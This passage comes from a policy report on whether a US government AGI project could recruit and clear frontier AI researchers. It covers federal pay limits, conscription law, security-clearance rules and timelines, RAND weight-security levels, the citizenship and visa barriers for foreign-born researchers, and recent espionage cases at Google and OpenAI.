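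Congress has freed other federal bodies from the ordinary pay limits. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company funded by its own revenue, was paying its chief executive about $8 million a year in 2020. Trump publicly attacked the salary that year, when he removed the authority's chairman in a dispute over outsourcing technology jobs to foreign workers. With an AGI project, politicians would have to defend hundreds of salaries like this, each more than twelve times the president's own, and many for people who were already rich. They would do so soon after the administration had cut the federal workforce by a net 278,000 (Federal News Network, *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers*, 2026).

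The obstacle is therefore legal and political rather than financial. Politicians can change the law quickly after a frightening event, and Congress might well do so if it had already decided to spend hundreds of billions on the project. It seems less likely that a government would build the project first and then find that voters accepted the salaries.

### What researchers will trade for pay

Researchers weigh more than pay when they choose a job. The best-known evidence is Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (*Management Science*, 2004). Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates, many of them finishing postdoctoral posts, about their recent job offers. He compared offers made to the same person, because the most able scientists tend to be offered both more pay and more freedom, which would make comparisons between people misleading. Employers who let scientists publish and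 take part in the wider scientific community offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay.

The comparison is clever, but it rests on several dozen people with more than one job offer, in a different field in the 1990s. The discount is also much smaller than the one a civil-service project would need. Moving from OpenAI's London average to the General Schedule ceiling would cut pay by about 94% including shares, or about 80% excluding them. Stern's result shows that scientists give up some pay for other things they value, but not whether they would give up nearly all of it.

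The scientists in Stern's study accepted lower pay in exchange for openness, which a secret project would not allow. By his account, the project should have to pay more than an open laboratory, but it would offer less. However, frontier researchers have already accepted a good deal of secrecy, since their companies publish little about how they train their best models. A classified project would take away the freedom they still have to speak publicly. Curi describes loose company policies that let researchers announce successes, mock rivals and argue about AI on X.

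How much this matters probably varies a lot between people. For their 2014 paper *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral students about jobs in industry. Most preferred jobs that let them publish, but about a third would have given up publishing for no extra pay, while others wanted a lot more money. Secrecy may be hardest on young researchers, who need visible work to get their next job. Someone who thinks publishing AI methods is dangerous might even be attracted to a secure project.

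The project would also offer things researchers couldn't get elsewhere, chiefly the largest cluster of chips and a part in a historic effort. These may matter more to researchers who are already rich. Someone with $44 million gains less from another million than someone with a mortgage and no savings, so the pay cut might deter rich researchers less than its size suggests.

Anthropic's early employees can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company triples the gift, according to Mint. People who take up the offer evidently care about more than their own income. But someone who gives most of her pay away may still mind a pay cut, because her causes would lose the money.

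### Results from the Tech Force

The government's own recruiting gives some direct evidence, though about a different kind of worker. Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025) reported at the launch that the Tech Force aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists for its first group. By mid-November 2026 it had about 500 engineers at work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor said it was going "really well", and his office still expects to reach the goal.

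Much of the delay came after people had agreed to join. In May the programme had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started work. By June about 60 had. The Energy Department's chief information officer complained that onboarding took too long, and another federal official said the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. The Institute for Law & AI found that even the government's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months. One of the most flexible methods lets agencies borrow outside staff and share the cost of their pay, but it excludes employees of for-profit companies, including the frontier labs.

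The programme mostly recruits people early in their careers, for whom a federal salary may be a modest sacrifice. It also has a track for managers on unpaid leave from industry, which is closer to what an AGI project would need. Its partner companies include OpenAI, Google and xAI. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that the first of these managers was not due to start until around June, about six months after the launch.

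The shortfall is better evidence about the government's ability to hire than about researchers' willingness to join. Nobody has published how many people turned down an offer, and none of these jobs involved training a frontier model. The government took nearly a year to fill 500 ordinary engineering jobs. Meanwhile, the federal technology workforce had shrunk by about 16,700 since Trump took office, according to Federal News Network's count in June. If an AGI project used the same hiring process, it could lose months even if every researcher it approached said yes.

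### What the government could compel

If researchers turned down the money on offer, the government might try to force them to work. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence contracts ahead of a firm's other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities. But the Act's section on priority contracts expressly excludes "contracts of employment". An official could order Anthropic to train a model for the Pentagon, but a researcher who objected could still resign. If enough researchers resigned, the company might be unable to carry out the order.

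The Thirteenth Amendment supports this limit by banning involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to leave a job after taking an advance on wages. American courts also won't order someone to carry out a contract for personal work, although they may order damages for breaking one. A project could therefore offer large bonuses that researchers must repay if they leave early, but it couldn't force them to keep working. If Aschenbrenner's "reduced freedom to leave" means more than this, it would need some other legal basis.

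Military conscription is the main exception. The Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that a draft does not violate the Thirteenth Amendment, and the Army put drafted technicians to work on the atomic bomb. Congress also passed a law in 1950 to draft doctors and dentists, which is a precedent for drafting people by profession.

Drafting AI researchers would require a new act of Congress. The president's general power to induct people expired in 1973, and today's registration system covers only men aged 18 to 25. Congress would have to restore the power, raise the age limit, define who counts as an AI researcher, and decide whether to include women and what to do about foreigners. Drafted researchers would presumably become soldiers, under military pay and discipline. It is much less certain that the Constitution would allow the government to draft them into a civilian laboratory instead.

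Conscientious objection would protect few researchers. American law exempts people who oppose all war, and in *Gillette v. United States* (1971) the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to people who object only to a particular war. Someone who would fight for her country but thinks that racing to build AGI is reckless would probably not qualify.

Even a lawful draft might not produce much research. An officer can see whether a soldier has dug a trench, but it is much harder to tell whether a researcher has given her best judgement about why a training run went wrong. She could keep her good ideas to herself, and nobody would know. A draft therefore seems more useful for keeping clusters running than for designing the next model.

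Non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining competitors, are a milder way to keep them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has refused to enforce these clauses since 1872, and since 2024 it has applied the ban to contracts signed in other states. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year, on full pay. Congress could override California's rule for a national project, but a non-compete clause can't keep anyone who is content to stop working.

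Classification might do more than a non-compete clause to keep researchers from leaving. If the government classified the project's training methods, researchers who left could not use those methods at any employer without the right clearances. California law would not help them, since federal secrecy law applies there too. Their expertise would lose much of its market value when they resigned. Researchers who foresaw this might be more reluctant to join.

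### Leaving researchers with fewer alternatives

A researcher will join the project if its pay, work and conditions are together worth more to her than her outside option, the best work she could do if she did not join. The government can therefore recruit her by improving its offer or by making her outside option worse.

In an example with invented numbers, the project offers a researcher $700,000 a year. She would pay $800,000 a year for the chance to work on the most capable models and $500,000 a year to avoid the secrecy and the move, so the job is worth $1 million a year to her. A frontier lab offers her $3 million a year for similar work without those drawbacks. That job is worth $3.8 million a year to her, so she turns the project down.

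Now suppose the government takes control of the largest clusters, so that no private company can train a frontier model. Her best alternative is then a job at a trading firm that pays $900,000 for work she doesn't especially value. She joins the project, although it hasn't raised its offer and nobody has forced her to work. Ordering her to work would raise a constitutional problem, while restricting what companies may do with their chips is closer to ordinary regulation.

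The government could stop other labs from training large models by requiring a licence for training runs above a certain size and giving one only to its own project. In November, Dario Amodei suggested an authority to block training runs. That would be enough if officials used it against every lab except the one they controlled. A president might also try to use the Defense Production Act's power to allocate materials to send chips to the project, though the companies would probably challenge this in court.

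A ban would also make equity a weaker reason for researchers to stay at their companies. If investors believed that Anthropic could never again train a frontier model, its shares would presumably fall a long way. But its researchers would also have good reason to be angry with the people asking them to join the government project. If the government bought the labs outright, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation. Researchers would get cash for their shares, and some might retire.

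The method works best on people close to changing their minds. In the example, the researcher prefers the project to the trading firm by only $100,000 a year. A colleague who disliked secrecy a little more would choose the trading firm. People who join only because their other options have got worse are also likely to leave once they find something better, perhaps at a foreign rival.

A rule about chips also cannot stop researchers from choosing not to work. When few of them were rich, most of those shut out of frontier research would have needed another job, and the project might have been the most interesting one available. Anthropic's listing has given hundreds of people enough money that they never need to work again, and OpenAI's may do the same in 2027. If one of them values a year with her family at more than the $1 million that the project is worth to the researcher in the example,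 she will not join even if the government closes every private lab in the country.

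## Security clearances: who qualifies and how long they take

A researcher who accepts the government's offer cannot begin classified work until the government grants her a security clearance. She can't apply on her own. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor her (USFCR, *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, 2026) and show that her job requires access to classified information.

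The government classifies information as Secret if a leak could seriously damage national security, and as Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. An AGI project would probably classify its training methods and finished models as Top Secret, so most of its core staff would need clearances at that level.

### From the form to the decision

The applicant first fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages that covers her homes, jobs, relatives, close foreign contacts, travel abroad, debts and any recent illegal drug use. Lying on the form is a crime. Investigators check her answers against police, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her, including colleagues and neighbours.

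An adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that also carries out most of the investigations, is responsible for 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025).

Adjudicators follow Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which took effect in 2017. Its thirteen guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computer systems. Under each guideline, the directive lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that may offset them. For example, a large debt matters less if it came from a medical emergency and the applicant is paying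 it off. The adjudicator weighs the applicant's whole record, without a points system, and must refuse clearance if any doubt remains.

Some jobs also require access to sensitive compartmented information, which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods and is split into compartments so that few people know all of it. An agency has to establish that the researcher needs access to a particular compartment and review her file again, with close attention to her foreign ties. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. At the least, project staff who read intelligence about Chinese laboratories would need this access.

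The Energy Department has its own Q clearance, which is roughly equivalent to Top Secret. It gives access to Restricted Data, a legal category that covers nuclear weapons design and the production of nuclear material. The department itself decides who receives the clearance, using the same thirteen guidelines. People in its most sensitive nuclear jobs also undergo regular psychological evaluations and random drug tests. If the government housed the project at a weapons laboratory, researchers might need Q clearances to enter the buildings or use the computers, even though research on AI models is not in itself Restricted Data.

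### The citizenship rule

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves clearances for American citizens. Naturalised citizens qualify on the same terms as people born in the country, but permanent residents do not, however long they have lived there.

The limited access authorization is an exception to the citizenship requirement. It lets an agency with a compelling reason show a foreigner with special expertise classified information for one specific project. The agency cannot show her anything the government would refuse to release to her country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to check the last ten years of her life. For contractors' staff, these authorizations go no higher than Secret.

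A British researcher who has spent the past decade in London and San Francisco might meet these conditions. A Chinese citizen almost certainly would not, since the United States would not release the project's secrets to China. Even the British researcher could not see Top Secret work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris propose using these authorizations more widely, but this would do little for the project's core unless the government extended them to Top Secret work or classified more of the work as Secret. Classifying more work as Secret would also open it to Americans who had passed only the lighter Secret-level investigation.

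The citizenship rule comes from an executive order, so a president who wanted to keep particular foreign researchers could relax it without asking Congress. The government would still have to explain why it trusted them with secrets that Chinese intelligence badly wants.

### What would count against AI researchers

Financial trouble is the most common reason contractors' staff are denied clearance. Few frontier researchers have unpaid debts, but they are much more likely to have lived, studied or worked abroad, or to have family there. If they are denied, it will most likely be under the foreign influence guideline.

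Under that guideline, adjudicators consider whether someone abroad could pressure the applicant or divide her loyalties. The country matters a great deal, so parents in Beijing might well be a serious problem even though parents in Toronto rarely would be. The administrative judges who hear contractors' appeals place a heavy burden on applicants with close relatives in China. Some meet it by showing long residence and deep ties in the United States and little contact with the relatives.

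The Harrises fear that Chinese intelligence pressures researchers through these relatives, so the guideline addresses a real danger. But it covers a person's vulnerability as well as her conduct. A loyal researcher whom nobody has ever approached can still fail it because of where her parents live, which she can do little to change.

Foreign assets are easier to deal with because a researcher can sell them. A flat in Shanghai or shares in a Chinese start-up might trouble an adjudicator, but a modest foreign holding may not matter much if most of her wealth is in an American lab.

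Since 2017, dual citizenship has not by itself disqualified applicants, and they no longer have to give up a foreign passport. They must disclose the second nationality and use their American passport to enter and leave the United States. Past work for a foreign government, or for a company with close ties to one, would be a bigger obstacle than dual citizenship.

Drug use could affect clearances even for people with no foreign ties. The Institute for Law & AI reports that agencies often treat illegal use in the year before an application as disqualifying, including marijuana use that state law allows. The directive doesn't set a period, so agencies apply their own, and some tolerate almost no past use. Experts told the institute that this could disqualify or deter people in Silicon Valley in particular, because recreational use is more common there. A separate statute bars clearances for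 current unlawful users and addicts.

Applicants have more control over their drug use than over where their parents live. But if a project began suddenly, a researcher who had taken psychedelics the month before might have to wait most of a year before it was worth applying. If she hid the drug use and investigators found out, the lie would probably hurt her chances of getting a clearance more than the drug use itself.

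### How long it takes

The most useful official figures are for contractors, because most AGI researchers would probably work for a lab or a laboratory operator. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency now takes an average of 243 days to process an initial Top Secret clearance for a contractor. The agency presented this figure with its results for April to June 2026. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

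Other official figures are quite different because they measure different things. In the same quarter, Top Secret investigations took 60 days and Secret ones 40, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council, which oversees vetting across the government, omits adjudication and the slowest tenth of investigations from its figures. The second omission is serious for AI researchers, many of whom would probably fall in the slowest tenth because checking a life spent partly abroad takes longer.

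Government-wide averages for the whole process are also lower than the contractors' figures. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that these data include a very large number of military recruits. The typical recruit is young and has a short history to check, so the averages are a poor guide to how long a 35-year-old researcher from Montreal would wait.

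It is unclear whether the process is getting faster. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. Investigations have since sped up considerably, from a peak of 157 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases. But the Performance Accountability Council also reports that pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter. DCSA hopes AI will help. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" for a human to review. For contractors, adjudication is now the longest stage, so faster background checks would remove less than half of the wait.

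If clearing the project's researchers took the average time, many would still be waiting after six months, as half of them were in the invented example at the start. But the project would add only a few hundred people to the more than four million who hold clearances, so DCSA could assign its best investigators to these cases and process them first. A determined president could therefore probably get researchers cleared faster than the average suggests. The hardest cases would remain slow, because investigators cannot hurry a foreign government or easily interview someone's relatives in China.

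### What denial rates leave out

The government publishes denial rates much less regularly than processing times. In the mid-2010s, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported to Congress that some intelligence agencies denied well under 1% of cases and others several per cent. Taken at face value, these rates suggest that clearance denials would exclude too few researchers to matter much.

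Denial rates cover only people whose cases reached a decision. In a hypothetical lab of 400 researchers, 160 are not American citizens. Of the 240 citizens, 60 never apply because they have close family in China, have used drugs recently or do not want investigators questioning their neighbours. Another ten withdraw when the investigation turns up a problem. Adjudicators decide the remaining 170 cases and deny five. The denial rate is about 3%, but 235 of the 400 researchers have no clearance.

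Employers lower the denial rate further, because a contractor that needs someone at work soon has little reason to sponsor an applicant who looks likely to fail, and will pick someone else.

Some people who expect to be denied a clearance would get one, including many dual citizens and many people who used marijuana years ago. If the government took over a whole lab and told every citizen on the staff to apply, some of the 60 would get clearances. The denial rate would probably also rise, because the applicants would no longer be self-selected. Today's denial rates are therefore a poor predictor of how many of a lab's researchers would fail.

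### Living with a clearance

Vetting continues after a clearance is granted. Until a few years ago, the government reinvestigated Top Secret holders about every five years. It now runs automated checks on criminal, financial and other records continuously, under a system called continuous vetting. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled, according to ClearanceJobs. An alert can be trivial, but an unresolved one can stop someone from moving to a new contract or a more secret programme, and companies complain that DCSA gives them no reliable deadline for settling it. Managers of an AGI project would want to move people quickly to whichever training run was in trouble, and an unresolved alert could hold up those moves.

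Cleared staff also have to report planned personal trips abroad and close, continuing relationships with foreigners. This is a small burden for many defence workers, but it would be heavier for a researcher with friends, former classmates and in-laws in several countries.

The duty to submit writing for government review can last for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it first. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A researcher who left an AGI project over its safety practices might face the same review before she could publish a detailed account of why she left.

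Daily conditions would change most for people who work in closed facilities. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes buildings with armed guards, computers cut off from outside networks, and areas where staff may not carry phones or fitness trackers. Researchers could look up a new paper at their desks only if someone had already copied it onto the closed network. If a training run crashed at night, the engineer on call would have to drive in to fix it.

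Researchers could work under much the same conditions if countries were limiting AI research rather than if the US were racing China. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which concerns how to check that countries are obeying such limits, suggests that governments might make high-risk researchers work in closed facilities, on monitored devices and without their phones. A researcher who favoured the limits might accept these conditions more readily than one who had joined a race reluctantly.

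### RAND's highest security level

A government could also base its staffing rules on a framework designed for AI. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security for a model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that a thief would need to run it. The lowest level, SL1, should stop amateurs. The highest, SL5, should stop the most capable states, which might put 1,000 experts and a billion dollars into a single operation. The report prioritizes reducing the number of people who can access the weights.

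The most detailed account of what SL5 might mean for staff is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, a separate nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. It proposes five sensitivity levels for jobs. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's form, and the company would repeat the screening every 13 to 18 months. Staff at the third level would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth would give notice of travel, and those at the fifth would accept restrictions on what they did after leaving.

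The draft standard's closed network could include secure offices in San Francisco, connected to the data centres by encrypted links, so the standard does not require anyone to move to the desert. This would remove one of the larger drawbacks of the remote site Aschenbrenner envisions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota.

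*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) estimates that a lab would need at least five years and active government support to reach SL5. The Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. On either timeline, a project that began in 2027 and required SL5 from the first day would have nowhere suitable for its researchers to work, even if they all had clearances.

### Ways to lose fewer people

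Interim clearances would shorten the wait. An agency can grant one after an early review of the form and some quick record checks, then withdraw it if the full investigation finds problems. The Institute for Law & AI found that this can save several months, and one person it interviewed said that the Pentagon had recently cut the wait for an interim clearance to days or weeks. But some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

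The Performance Accountability Council reports that about 80% of people being vetted start work before the final decision. This overstates how much an AGI project could gain from early starts. Only about half of agencies supplied data, the figure includes many low-risk jobs, and permission to start a job doesn't include access to classified information. Interim clearances also go most readily to people whose forms raise no concerns. A researcher with parents in Beijing, for example, would save the most time with an interim clearance but is among the least likely to get one.

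The institute's larger proposal is a national AI reserve corps of specialists who would get clearances in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until an emergency. The government would train them together and could call on each for up to 130 days a year. The institute designed the corps for crises lasting days or weeks, such as the theft of a dangerous model. A project lasting years would need a different form of employment, but it could recruit people who already had clearances, and the screening would already have identified specialists who could not get one.

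The direct cost would be small. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency upwards of $5,000, so clearing 500 researchers would cost about $2.5 million, half of one researcher's annual pay in the earlier example of a well-funded project. It would be harder to persuade people to accept years of monitoring and travel reports for a project that might never exist. Clearances also lapse, and a contractor's employee who has gone more than two years without classified access needs a new one. The institute leaves the question of how to maintain clearances to later research.

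Its interviews offer rare direct evidence of researchers' willingness to join. Several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less likely to join a programme under the Department of Homeland Security, because of its bureaucracy and because they objected to some of its work. The interviews were few and concerned short-term service, but they suggest that some researchers would accept vetting from some agencies and not others, so the choice of host agency would affect how many researchers would join.

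The institute's plan also excludes non-citizens. Partial background checks could include them, since a lab can vet a foreigner whom the government could not clear. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could investigate lab staff using only parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting clearances. This would be quicker and less intrusive than a full investigation, and it might satisfy a government that wanted to guard private labs under soft nationalization.

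Labs could not vet researchers well by themselves. A company can't search classified intelligence files, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may be too weak for SL5 without government help. American law also generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, so a lab that turned away everyone with Chinese relatives would risk lawsuits unless the government required it to. The executive order that the Harrises want would address this. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict vetting could slow research and make labs less attractive to top researchers.

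The last remedy is to let people without clearances do some of the work. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs does not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, and that SL5's strictest rules would apply only to small groups. If so, a foreign researcher could study smaller models, build software tools or design safety tests in an ordinary office, and cleared colleagues could apply her work inside the secure facility.

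The draft standard seems stricter. Thiergart and colleagues put the whole research network, including the part without the weights, inside closed zones. Anyone below the highest sensitivity level, even at the fourth level, would need a constant escort there, and at least two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Under these rules, nearly anyone who ran experiments on the main network would need the strictest vetting. The Task Force may relax this early draft, but it shows how an inner circle meant for a few people who handle weights could grow to include most of the researchers.

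The government also has a reason to require clearances for more of the staff. A lab can lock its weights in one building, but its best ideas are in documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* finds that protecting such ideas from the most capable states could require isolated sites, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Outer tiers would therefore retain the most researchers if the government mainly feared the theft of finished models. If it also wanted to keep the methods secret, the researchers who invent them would have to work in the inner tier, and the project would lose those who cannot get a clearance.

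## Foreign-born researchers and the citizenship barrier

The citizenship rule would probably keep more willing researchers out of the project than any other part of the clearance process. Nobody has published how many people at the frontier labs it would affect. The available figures show where researchers were born or went to university, and many people born abroad are now American citizens.

### Where the researchers come from

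The most quoted figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in July 2023. It found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The career data are from September 2022, though writers often date the finding to its publication.

Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal ranked researchers at American institutions by the number of AI papers they published between 2010 and 2021, by citations, and by h-index, a score that combines the two. The top hundred on each list came to 217 different people. Abdulla and Chahal then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for evidence that each person was born or had studied abroad, and found it for 152. Fifty of these came from China, 14 from India, ten from Britain and nine from Taiwan.

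The sample differs considerably from the staff of a frontier lab. About three-quarters of the 217 worked at universities when they published, and most of those from abroad were over 45. A single foreign degree was enough to be counted among the 152, so an American with a master's from Oxford would be included. Abdulla and Chahal did not record anyone's legal status.

Researchers with recent conference papers are closer to the people a project would want. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied leading researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Of those working at American institutions in 2019, 31% had first degrees from American universities, 27% from Chinese ones and 11% from Indian ones, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*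 (VnExpress) reports that by 2022 the Chinese share had risen to 38% and the American share to 37%, so nearly two-thirds had taken their first degree abroad.

A researcher's first degree is an imperfect guide to their origin. Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora, grew up in China and then studied at Berkeley. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* points out that MacroPolo's method counts people like him as American.

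Much less information is available about individual labs. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, notes that company figures are not public. The Harrises had only one anonymous researcher's estimate, of well over half. When Meta launched its superintelligence lab in June 2025, it named 11 new researchers in a memo seen by The New York Times. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China. Immigrants also founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes's 2025 list of promising AI start-ups, according to IFP, a think tank that favours skilled immigration. Famous hires and founders may not be representative of a lab's staff, but 60% foreign-born seems a reasonable working assumption for its core researchers.

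### Who the rule would bar

These figures mix together people in four legal positions, and the citizenship rule bars only two of them, permanent residents and visa holders. Permanent residents, who hold green cards, can live in the country indefinitely and work for almost any private employer, but they remain citizens of another country. Visa holders can stay for a limited time, usually to do a particular job. The rule does not affect the other two groups, naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

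Roughly half of all immigrants in the United States have become citizens. If the same were true at a lab where 60% of the core researchers were foreign-born, the rule would bar 30% of the core. But AI researchers are mostly young, and many came recently as students, so fewer have probably had time to naturalise. If only a quarter had done so, the rule would bar 45%. The project might be unable to clear 30% to 45% of a typical lab's core researchers, even before checking their finances or families. This range is a rough guess, but treating CSET's 70% as the share barred would greatly overstate the loss.

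An immigrant normally has to hold a green card for five years before becoming a citizen, or three if married to an American. People born in any one country can receive only about 7% of employment-based green cards each year, so those from China and India wait longest. In 2023 CSET estimated that a Chinese AI professional with an advanced degree would wait about four years for a green card. Indians in the same category whose turn came in November 2022 had waited at least 11. Including the five years with a green card, a Chinese researcher would need about nine years to become eligible for a clearance and an Indian researcher at least 16. Accomplished researchers can often use a faster "extraordinary ability" category, so some of the people the project most wanted would have waited less.

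Immigration law already lets the head of the CIA and immigration officials waive most of the residence requirement for naturalisation when someone has made an extraordinary contribution to national security, up to a limit of five people a year. If Congress raised that limit to a few hundred, the project could seek citizenship for trusted foreign researchers instead of exceptions to the clearance rules. The researchers would have to want American citizenship, and those from China and India would lose their original citizenship, because neither country allows dual nationality.

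### Visas and employers

Most visa holders could not simply move from a lab to a new government employer. Under the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, an employer petitions for a named person to do a particular job. The worker can change employers only after the new one files its own petition. Workers who lose their jobs generally have 60 days to find another sponsor, switch to another status or leave the country. A Google DeepMind researcher who came from London on an L-1, the visa multinational companies use to transfer their own staff, cannot use it to work for anyone else.

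If the government bought a lab and kept it running as the same business, H-1B visas could continue, because a company that takes over another's obligations does not need new petitions. A new national laboratory would have to petition for each researcher it hired. Even a lab that moved its own H-1B staff to a secure site in another state would have to file amended petitions.

Changing employers could also disrupt a researcher's green-card application, which her company normally sponsors. The new employer would often have to restart the sponsorship, although she could usually keep her place in the queue if the government had approved the first petition. Someone who had waited nine years might not want to take the risk. Researchers who apply on the basis of extraordinary ability can sponsor themselves, so they are freer to move.

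Visa holders would suffer most if the government closed private frontier training to draw researchers into the project. The labs would presumably lay off many of the people who could not join. A laid-off citizen could take the trading-firm job in the earlier example. An H-1B holder would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and a lab in London, Toronto or Beijing might hire her before she found one. The policy would bring some reluctant Americans into the project but push foreign researchers out of the country.

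Recent changes to immigration rules mostly affect people who have not yet reached the labs. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. Frontier labs can easily pay it, but the universities and small start-ups where many lab researchers begin their careers may not be able to. The administration also replaced the equal-odds H-1B lottery with one that favours people in higher pay tiers for their occupation. Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, points out that the new lottery could put a mid-career event planner ahead of an AI engineer just starting out.

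The Gold Card, which the government began selling in December 2025, offers faster green-card approval for $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee. Kraus notes that Chinese and Indian buyers might still wait years because of per-country limits. A lab could afford to buy cards for its best researchers, but those researchers would still not qualify for clearances. Also in December 2025, immigration officials froze green-card and citizenship applications from nationals of 19 countries, including Iran. Such a freeze can keep a researcher from getting a clearance even when she has met every requirement for citizenship.

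### The security case

In the most sweeping recent demand for exclusion, Senate Intelligence Committee chair Tom Cotton and ten other Republican senators asked the energy secretary in January 2026 to bar Chinese citizens from every national laboratory site and from the laboratories' information and technology. The senators claimed that as many as 3,200 Chinese citizens, not counting permanent residents, had been approved for access in recent years (The Washington Times, 2026). They feared that some would pass on secrets from the Genesis Mission.

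The senators argued that vetting could not solve the problem because screeners had too many people to check and could not reliably identify members of the Chinese Communist Party. They added that the Chinese government could coerce even a scientist with no links to it into handing over what she had learned. China had obtained American nuclear warhead secrets in the 1990s, so the senators had some reason to worry about the laboratories in particular.

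The figure of 3,200 is a poor measure of how many people could access secrets, because many of the laboratories do mainly open research. A ban would also make little difference to the classified core of an AGI project, which Chinese citizens could not join anyway. But if the project were at a national laboratory, the senators' policy would exclude them even from the outer tiers that don't require a clearance.

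The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows how much a single employee can take. Ding, a Chinese citizen, became a permanent resident in 2021. San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During this time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he founded another.

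In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors have proved theft by a man trying to start a company, but if the company had succeeded, Google's methods would still have reached China.

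In a more recent case, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who is a Saudi citizen and an American permanent resident, in October 2026, Mint reported. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used, and he is charged with intercepting conversations. No court has yet tested the allegations. The complaint does not accuse him of spying, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, but prosecutors have said that more serious charges may follow.

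Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative, and that he replied he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*). A judge first ordered him held as a flight risk, but by late November he was free on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

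The citizenship rule would have kept both men out of classified work. But Alfozan had an American citizenship interview scheduled for 6 November. If he had naturalised before joining a project, the rule would no longer have applied to him, and adjudicators would have had to find and weigh his foreign contacts. The rule also doesn't keep out Americans who spy. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were born in the United States, held high clearances and sold secrets to Moscow for years.

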